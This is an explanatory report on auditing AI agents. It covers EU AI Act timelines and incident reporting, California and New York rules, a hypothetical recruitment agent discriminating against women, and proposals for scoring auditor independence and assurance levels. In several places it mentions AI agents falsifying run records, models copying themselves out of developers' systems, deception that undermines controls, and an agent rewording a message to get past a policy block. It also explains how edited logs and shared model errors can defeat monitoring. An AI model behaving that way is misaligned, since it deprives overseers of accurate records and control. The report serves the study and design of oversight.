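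More frequent checks would also produce more false alarms. If an agent compares 1,000 firms with 20 duties each and wrongly flags 1% of the results, the regulator's staff have 200 false findings to investigate every time it runs. They could let the agent dismiss the doubtful ones, but then they would be relying on its judgement, much as Purolea did. The FDA told Purolea that a qualified person must review and clear what an agent produces. That would be a sensible rule for a regulator too, but the number of qualified people would still limit how often it could inspect.

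## The EU AI Act and two US state laws: monitoring, incident reports and regulators' access

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses all four types of audit for AI systems that could seriously harm people, including hiring software. It requires automatic logs, continuing monitoring, reports of serious incidents, outside audits in some cases, and access for regulators. In July 2026, the EU postponed most duties for these systems until at least December 2027. Separate rules cover developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only companies that develop the most powerful models.

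### Which agents the EU law covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says an agent is typically an AI system containing a general-purpose model, so the rules for both systems and models can apply.

The Act's rules for AI systems depend on their purpose. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt unless they profile people, so a tool that scores job applicants will rarely be exempt. The Act calls the company that develops a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

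This is close to the purpose-based definition that Wright and colleagues recommended for New York City. But a single instruction can change an agent's purpose, such as when a manager asks a general office agent to rank CVs. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The manager's employer could become responsible for the agent's tests, logs and monitoring plan without realising it.

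The rules for models apply to the companies that develop them, and are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, it can also consider the model's autonomy and use of tools, which makes the category relevant to agents.

Many agents face few requirements under either set of rules. The shop's refund agent is not high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the shop to log refunds, monitor the agent or report its mistakes. The shop must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The developer of the underlying model may have to manage systemic risks, but these don't include overpaid refunds. While preparing the Act, EU officials estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

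The AI Act also has a gap in its coverage of unreleased agents. One of its clauses, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers harm, such as the Hugging Face attack, that occurs during a developer's own tests.

### What applies in December 2026

The postponement is part of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

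| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Applies since August 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Apply since August 2025, but models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those developers | Apply since August 2026 |
| Automatic logs and monitoring by deployers (Articles 12 and 26) | Start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
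| Monitoring and incident reports by providers (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally apply, but no system yet counts as high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides on its original proposal, explains that such duties have no practical effect during the delay, because the article that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply yet. Until it does, no system is legally high-risk and no company has the duties that follow. The final law postpones the same article. A company whose hiring agent discriminates today may be breaking other laws, but the AI Act doesn't require it to report the incident.

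A high-risk system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply with the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider has sold one copy by that date, later copies of the same design are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns. Developers of agents often replace the underlying model, and the Omnibus doesn't say whether that counts as a significant change in design.

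### A recruitment agent that goes wrong

Suppose a software company starts selling a recruitment agent in January 2028, when the full rules apply. The agent uses another company's model to read applications and decide who gets an interview. On 1 March the software company switches the agent to a newer version of that model, and it begins rejecting applicants with career gaps. Many of them are well qualified, and most are women.

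The first chance to catch the fault comes before the update. If the change is a "substantial modification", the software company must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the company carries out this assessment itself. It also makes the first judgement about whether the change is substantial, so if it considers a new model to be a routine update, it might not repeat the assessment.

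Once the new version is running, both companies must monitor it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign competent people to oversee the agent and to follow the software company's monitoring instructions. The software company must collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this includes data on how the agent interacts with other AI systems, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. That could matter if applicants use their own agents to write their applications.

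None of these articles specifies how often to check a system or which metrics to track. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their product, but it also leaves room for weak plans.

A good plan would find this fault quickly. Suppose 100 women apply each week and the update cuts the share who get an interview from 40% to 20%. Chance alone would typically move the weekly figure by about 5 percentage points, so a 20-point fall would stand out within a week. If the companies track only how fast the employer fills its vacancies, they may see nothing wrong. In this example, a recruiter eventually notices how few women are getting interviews.

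| Date in 2028 | What happens | Days since the fault began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The software company updates the agent | 0 |
| 20 April | The employer identifies likely discrimination, suspends the agent, and tells the software company and then the authority | 50 |
| 5 May | The software company's deadline for reporting to the authority | 65 |
| 12 May | The authority's deadline for taking appropriate measures, if the report came on the last day | 72 |

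The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did, and at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The authority then has seven days to act. These limits cover only the last 22 of the 72 days. The first 50 depend on how well the companies monitor the agent, and the 15-day limit starts later for a company that monitors less carefully.

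The deadline shortens to two days for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries. If the software company's customers in Spain, Poland and Italy had the same problem, its report could be due on 22 April. The company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

But the provider has to report only a "serious incident". Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines this as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sex discrimination in hiring probably qualifies as a breach of those laws. But if the agent rejected qualified men and women at random, the provider might not have to report it, even though the employer would lose good candidates and thousands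 of people might lose a fair chance at a job.

After reporting, the software company must investigate without delay. It must tell the authorities before changing the agent during the investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In practice, it should save the faulty version and its records before returning to the old model.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't explicitly require them to record a model's reasoning. A log that shows only who was rejected could reveal that women did worse, but not that career gaps were the reason. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, so if nobody noticed the fault until October, the employer might already have deleted the records from March. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most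 mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Rejected applicants have more basis for a complaint than those in New York City, where complaints revealed very little. The employer must tell them that it uses a high-risk AI system, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authority. But each applicant sees only their own rejection, and this kind of discrimination shows up only in the pattern of decisions across many applicants.

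### What an authority can demand

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will supervise most high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system, as far as their work requires. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

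The source code might not help much with this agent, because the software company's code may only pass applications to the model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training. An authority would probably learn more by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap. General EU product law lets authorities make unannounced inspections and obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use these powers remotely. An inspector could therefore test the agent without the provider knowing, which would make it hard for the provider to prepare a better-behaved version.

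The software company may not know what changed in the model. If the authority can't get this information itself, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office must supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

The route is different if one company makes both the model and the agent. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it instead of the national authorities, and OpenAI would report serious incidents to the office. The Omnibus gives the office powers over these systems that METR did not have when it investigated OpenAI. The office's staff can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms, with a court's approval where national law requires it. The office can also order a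 company to preserve data and explain its system, and it can hire independent auditors. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

Central supervision can also cause delays. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these systems must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, a limit longer than the 72 days in the example.

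### Where the Act requires outside audits

The Act assigns scheduled audits to "notified bodies", organisations that governments have authorised to check products. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need one, so no outside auditor would visit the recruitment company on a schedule. VDE, a German technology association, explains that biometric systems need a notified body when there are no suitable technical standards for the provider to follow. The Omnibus extends these periodic audits to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

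The procedure is thorough where it applies. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines how the provider designs and tests its systems, and it must assess any change that could affect compliance. It can visit the premises, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. It must then carry out "periodic audits", but the annex doesn't set an interval. The provider also generally chooses and pays the notified body, which limits the body's independence.

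Notified bodies may also lack experience with agents. They must apply for authorisation by type of technology, and the Omnibus puts "Agentic AI" in a category for emerging technologies that no other category covers. A body could hold authorisation for this category mainly because it understands some other new technology.

### Inspecting the model and reporting its incidents

The AI Office can ask a general-purpose model's developer for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and may request access to the model, including its source code.

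This is external inspection triggered by an event. It doesn't let the AI Office monitor a model's agents continuously, so the office depends on developers, scientists and national authorities to tell it when to inspect.

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

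| Rules | Time allowed for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents |
| Code of Practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
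| RAISE Act | 72 hours |

The Code's five-day limit for reporting security breaches is the most relevant to agents that escape their restrictions, because it covers cases of a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages lets the AI Office learn of a problem early without forcing the developer to guess at the cause.

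The Code also asks for scheduled reviews. At least once a year, developers assess whether their safety framework, which sets out how they manage severe risks, is adequate and whether they have followed it. They update their risk report on their most capable models at least every six months.

### How California and New York compare

SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern disasters, so neither would require a report about the recruitment agent. California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

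Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that uses deception to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. A developer has some room to dispute whether each condition is met, so agents that falsify their records, as some did in the July 2026 incident, would not automatically trigger a report.

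Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with their reasons within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Covering internal use is an advantage over the EU's rules for high-risk systems, because some of the most powerful agents work inside AI companies before anyone can buy them.

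New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then revised it to follow California's law closely, including the yearly review. The main difference for audits is that New York's deadline for developers to report an incident is 12 days earlier than California's. New York is also setting up an office for these developers within its Department of Financial Services, a regulator used to supervising large firms. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

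Neither state requires an outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. As a result, the states receive developers' own accounts of their risks and incidents. Employees who report violations may be the best check on whether those accounts are complete. SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

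### What authorities have done so far

The powers over high-risk systems can't have produced any cases, because no system is legally high-risk yet. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers for four months. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agenda for a September meeting of the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work, listed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. It compares the agenda to the plan of a regulator with cases under way. The agenda is weak evidence of active cases, since officials can discuss incidents without investigating any.

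California has moved faster against OpenAI, but it is seeking $2,500 per violation, the amount in the state's unfair-competition law, which is far below SB 53's maximum.

Staffing is a problem in the EU. In December 2025 the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new supervision of AI systems, 15 of whom could come from other work. That is fewer than the 117 that national authorities would have needed to do the same job separately, but the 53 would supervise products from some of the world's largest technology companies, including AI built into the biggest online platforms and search engines. The final law requires only that the office have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget process.

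The Commission also said that the AI Office doesn't have to meet the independence requirements for national authorities, because it has their powers but isn't a national authority itself. The office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry, although the exemption doesn't make the office dependent on the companies it inspects.

Many member states were late in setting up their authorities, and the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late too. The Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025 but didn't open a consultation on a draft until 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

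### The argument over the burden

These delays gave companies a strong argument for more time, because without standards a provider might pay for a compliance system and then have to rebuild it. According to the Omnibus, the burden was heavier than expected. European banks welcomed the postponement (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Banks already get some relief under the Act, because following the financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the deployer's duty to monitor.

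Some critics wanted much more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. By contrast, civil-society groups, including the digital-rights network EDRi, opposed the Omnibus, arguing that it weakened protections before people had been able to use them and rewarded companies and governments for being unprepared.

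The case for delay is much stronger for the technical requirements than for incident reporting. A provider needs detailed standards to know whether its data or accuracy is good enough, but far less guidance to tell an authority that its hiring agent has been rejecting women. The EU could have started incident reporting in August 2026 for the uses on its list and postponed the rest. Authorities would then have had 16 months of reports before the technical requirements began, and a better idea of which faults their small staffs should look for.

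## An invoice-matching agent audited by itself, by its owner and by outsiders

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require those logs to reveal later edits. The Act also doesn't say whether an auditor may use the same AI model as the system it audits. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem (2026) argues that these gaps can undermine an audit even when the auditor is an outsider. Ghanem proposes scoring every audit of an agent on three scales of independence and tries out the idea on an imaginary agent that checks invoices.

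### Three scales of independence

The scales cover the auditor's position, the software it shares with the agent, and the evidence it uses.

| Score | Position | Software | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some parts differ, but the auditor and the agent share tools | Logs that the provider controls |
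| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different vendor's model | Signed records, with an outside witness holding a fingerprint of the log |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | Models from several vendors, plus fixed rules for the most important checks | Records from protected hardware that certifies which program produced them |

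The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log's contents. Any later edit changes the code, so it no longer matches the witness's copy. A provider could still invent an entry before signing it, so the top score requires certified hardware. If a vendor won't disclose what its model is built on, the audit scores at most 1 for software.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, because someone hiding a fault has to defeat only one of the three protections. For example, a regulator's inspector who reads doctored logs will reach the wrong conclusion, however independent the inspector is.

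### What each audit can detect

The agent in the example compares each invoice with its purchase order and delivery receipt, and flags any that don't match. Ghanem considers faults including a duplicate invoice with altered payee details and a log of flagged invoices that an operator later edits.

| | The agent attests to its own work | The owner's audit team | An outside firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
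| Model | The agent's own | One from the same family | Another vendor's, plus fixed rules |
| Evidence | The agent's monthly statement | The provider's logs | Signed and certified records |
| Scores for position, software and evidence | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Duplicate invoice | May detect | May detect | Must detect |
| Edited log | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Must detect |
| Grade | 0 | 0 | 2 |

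An agent that attests to its own work can't report the duplicate if it didn't notice it. A reader also can't tell from the agent's statement whether someone has changed the log.

The owner's audit team uses a second agent to repeat the matching. This agent may catch a duplicate that the first one missed, but it tends to miss the same ones because it runs on a similar model and reaches the data through the same software. It also can't tell that the log was edited, because it has only the edited version. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents has a similar design, but adds older models as checkers.

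If its fixed rules are written correctly, the outside firm will catch the duplicate. The rules treat every invoice the same way, so a second invoice for a delivery the company has already paid for fails the match, however an AI model judges it. The firm will also catch the edit because the log no longer matches the witness's fingerprint.

The owner's team can't get a higher grade than the agent's own statement because both audits score 0 for software, and the lowest score limits the grade. The team's better position and evidence therefore can't raise its grade. This is reasonable if the worry is deliberate concealment, because an operator who wants to hide a bad payment can edit the log and defeat both audits. It still seems harsh on the team, which will find at least some honest mistakes.

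The evidence scale may overrate the reliability of evidence at its lower end. It is based on the assumption that an agent can't alter logs its provider controls, but in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of some run records.

### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose 1,000 invoices are faulty and the agent misses 10% of them, or 100. If a second check also misses 10%, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's, it will miss 10 of those 100, so the two checks together miss 1% of the faulty invoices. If the second check misses exactly the same invoices as the agent, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

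Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If each misses a share m of the faults, and r is the correlation between their errors (0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones), then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m).

With m = 10% and r = 0.5, the two checks together miss 5.5%. The second check catches 45% of what the agent missed. It would catch 90% if its errors were unrelated to the agent's.

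For the invoice case, Ghanem assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. That auditor catches 9.9% of the duplicates the agent missed. If the owner's team then reports 60% of what it finds, it reports only 5.9% of the missed duplicates. The outside firm's rules find every duplicate, and Ghanem assumes that a firm paid by its client reports 90% of them.

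These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts. Plausible changes to the two assumptions behind the 5.9% figure produce values from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, for example by phoning the supplier about the new bank account.

It also leaves out false alarms, which can make a redundant check worse than no check. Suppose the agent passes 1,000 invoices, of which 10 are faulty. A second check misses the same 10 and wrongly holds back 50 good ones. The company now pays 950 invoices, so the faulty share rises from 1% to 1.05%, and somebody has to sort out the 50 that were held back.

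Engineers encountered shared errors long before AI. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. The study tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of 1,000 questions. In the main set, each model read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

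The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges. For nine judges the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On the other two sets of questions, the best single model did better than the majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

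Ambiguity in some of the questions, where a "wrong" answer may only be an unpopular one, doesn't explain the result. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' answers were still worth only 2.67 votes. By a rougher version of the same measure, ten people's answers were worth between four and six votes.

*CARE*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, attributes the judges' shared errors to common influences, such as a preference for long answers or a certain style. Because of these influences, averaging the judges' scores can amplify a mistake.

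Using models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. If two checks that each miss 10% of faults had these correlations, an auditor using another model from the agent's own vendor would catch 51% of the agent's misses, and one using a different vendor's model would catch 55%. This small gain fits poorly with Ghanem's software scale, in which the catch rate rises from 9.9% for a same-family auditor to 50.9% for one using another vendor's model.

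Kohli didn't test two copies of the same model, which probably share many more errors. The choice of vendor may also matter more when someone attacks the agent, because a hidden instruction in an invoice that works on one model may well work on closely related ones. But for ordinary mistakes, the owner's team would probably gain more by adding a fixed rule for duplicates than by switching vendors, and the team doesn't need an outside firm to add one.

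A panel of models can still be useful if a person, rather than a vote, settles its disagreements. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If a person had correctly settled the other 681, the error rate would have been 2.9%, about a tenth of the best single model's. But that person would have had to review about two thirds of the questions.

These were classification questions, and most of the models are now well behind the best. Nobody has published an equivalent measurement for audits of agents, so the size of the shared error there is unknown.

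### Two outside comments and the replies

Two outsiders responded to the protocol in October 2026, and Ghanem answered both in a revised version the following month.

Taiko Toeda of MOBIUS, a company in Tokyo, reproduced the calculations and challenged what they implied about adding auditors. Ghanem had assumed that no auditor sharing the agent's software can catch certain faults, so beyond some point extra auditors achieve nothing. Toeda objected that a correlation measured between pairs of judges can't establish this, because faults might instead vary in difficulty, and then each extra auditor would still catch a few more. The revised version calculates the results for both possibilities, using a correlation close to Kohli's.

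| Number of checks | Faults that all miss, if errors are independent | If faults vary in difficulty | If some faults defeat every check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 9 | Almost none | 0.9% | 4.6% |

The last two columns are identical when there are only two checks, so distinguishing them requires a test with three or more. Ghanem accepted the objection and now treats about 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data.

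Kohli's results allow a rough test because they include how often all nine judges failed together. Given the judges' average error rate and correlation, Ghanem's original assumption predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 160 of the 1,000 questions. Toeda's alternative, that questions vary in difficulty, predicts about 50. Kohli counted 51, so Toeda's alternative fits much better, at least for this task. Extra auditors may therefore be more useful than Ghanem first thought, provided that any one of them can raise an alarm without winning a vote.

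Toeda also pointed out that nobody can buy the perfectly independent auditor in Ghanem's comparison, which would cut the combined miss rate to 1%. In the revised model, the combined rate is 4.9% with another vendor's model. It is 1.4% with the best software score, for faults that fixed rules can't settle.

The other response came from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification systems. Hillier applied the protocol to his company's own systems and scored them 2 for position and 2 for evidence. Ghanem reports this as an example but not as a finding because, as Hillier acknowledged, a company that scores itself earns a 0 for position.

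Certisyn also tested its checking tool on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. Ghanem welcomed the test because the protocol's own model leaves out false alarms, but noted that the test didn't involve auditing agents. The sample was also small, so a tool that raises false alarms on almost 5% of clean cases would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 60.

The revised version includes the caveat that the overall grade can mislead. In the model, an internal team with the best software and evidence gets only grade 1 because of its position. Yet it exposes 51.6% of the faults it is worst at finding, compared with 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on every scale. Buyers should therefore ask for all three scores.

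### What the record has to show

Even an independent auditor needs a usable record. *Auditable Agents* sets out five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the record before defending a verdict. They would apply to the invoice agent roughly as follows.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| What did the agent do? | The invoice number, amount and payee, since "payment approved" is not enough |
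| In what context? | Earlier attempts, blocked actions, retries and approvals |
| Did it follow the policy? | The policy in force at the time, and every detail the policy depends on |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from the person who gave the task, through any other agents, to the tool that made the payment |
| Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. If the policy requires a manager to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, but the log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.

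The record also has to include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, hits a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

### Claims an auditor can check

An auditor also needs a precise claim to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires four things of a claim before anyone looks at the evidence:

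- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of these, so no auditor can check it. "A person approves every external email" is better, but it lacks a named policy, a period and records. Zhao makes it auditable by claiming that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of the firm's approval policy. Under that policy, a person must approve the recipient and the attachment in advance through the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions. An auditor can settle the claim using the agent's log, the server's log of permissions and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

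Zhao works through five made-up situations to show what an auditor could conclude from each.

| Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| All three records agree about one email | That email complied, but the claim also covers every other email |
| Someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete server log has no permission for the email | The claim is false |
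| The firm lost the server log for the hour in question | Undecidable for that email |
| The gateway shows four emails, but the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

A single clear violation disproves the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the log. Suppose an agent sends three approved emails and one unapproved email in a month, and logs only the approved ones. An auditor who has only that log can't tell this month from one in which the agent sent only the three approved emails. Any yes-or-no verdict would be wrong in one of the two cases, so "undecidable" has to be a possible verdict.

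Forcing an answer would also create bad incentives. A firm could pass by losing its logs if auditors treated missing records as compliance, while treating them as violations would mean accusing firms of breaches that may never have happened. Zhao wants the auditor to name the record that would have settled the question and to report a lost log as a separate fault.

Signing a log doesn't solve the problem of missing entries, because a signature protects only the entries the log contains. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Linking the entries cryptographically exposed none of the 28, while a separate log outside that software exposed all of them.

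A company with an invoice agent already has a separate log of this kind in its bank statement. The statement lists every payment and the account that received it, including payments missing from the agent's log. The owner's audit team could compare the two logs without buying special hardware. The comparison could reveal a payment to the wrong account, but it couldn't show that the agent had flagged the invoice and an operator had deleted the warning. To catch such a deletion, the company could send a copy of each warning, as soon as the agent raises it, to someone the operator doesn't control.

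## Proposed audit schedules and prices for leading AI companies

Leading AI companies are hard to audit because they have many models, change them constantly and use some of the most powerful ones only internally. Two detailed proposals suggest how often to audit these companies and who should do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify the companies' claims about safety and security. Gomez and colleagues want each company to have an internal audit department that reports to its board.

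### Matching the audit to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing each part of a company about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and security practices change slowly, so they need a thorough review once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents can each trigger a review of whether the company's controls worked. The behaviour of live systems can change at any time, for example when an engineer loosens a filter, so software should monitor it continuously. A lead auditor then combines the results. A part that rarely changes may still need frequent audits if a failure there would be serious.

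Their main worry is that an auditor will reach the right conclusion about one system and apply it to the whole company. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. A review triggered only by releases would not have examined that model, but one triggered by training runs might have.

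### Certificates that lapse

An audit of a fast-changing system can be out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is not fully valid again until an auditor has reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

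AI auditors have not agreed on which changes are material, though financial auditors have thresholds for this. If every edited instruction counts, the certificate will hardly ever be valid. But a company could give an existing model access to customers' email without a review if only a new model counts.

Small changes can also add up, as ESMA warned about trading algorithms. Suppose a company makes 50 changes in a year and each raises measured risk by 1%. A rule that suspends the certificate when a single change adds 5% would never apply, although the risk would be 64% higher by the end of the year. Comparing each new version with the one the auditor examined would work better, because the certificate would then be suspended at the fifth change.

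That solution needs a reliable measure of risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra values the work of outside evaluators but thinks people talk about "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. If Cotra is right, auditors can already suspend a certificate when a company's records show that it has changed a model or a permission, but they can't yet do so when the danger passes a set level.

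### Four levels of assurance and their prices

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Length | Main access | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Sending requests to several versions of a model, plus some confidential information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 per audit |
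| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more per audit |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model in full, detailed logs, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
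| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all computing, plus inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new kinds of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The main difference between the first two levels is that an AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests. The AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and only the top two levels address deliberate deception.

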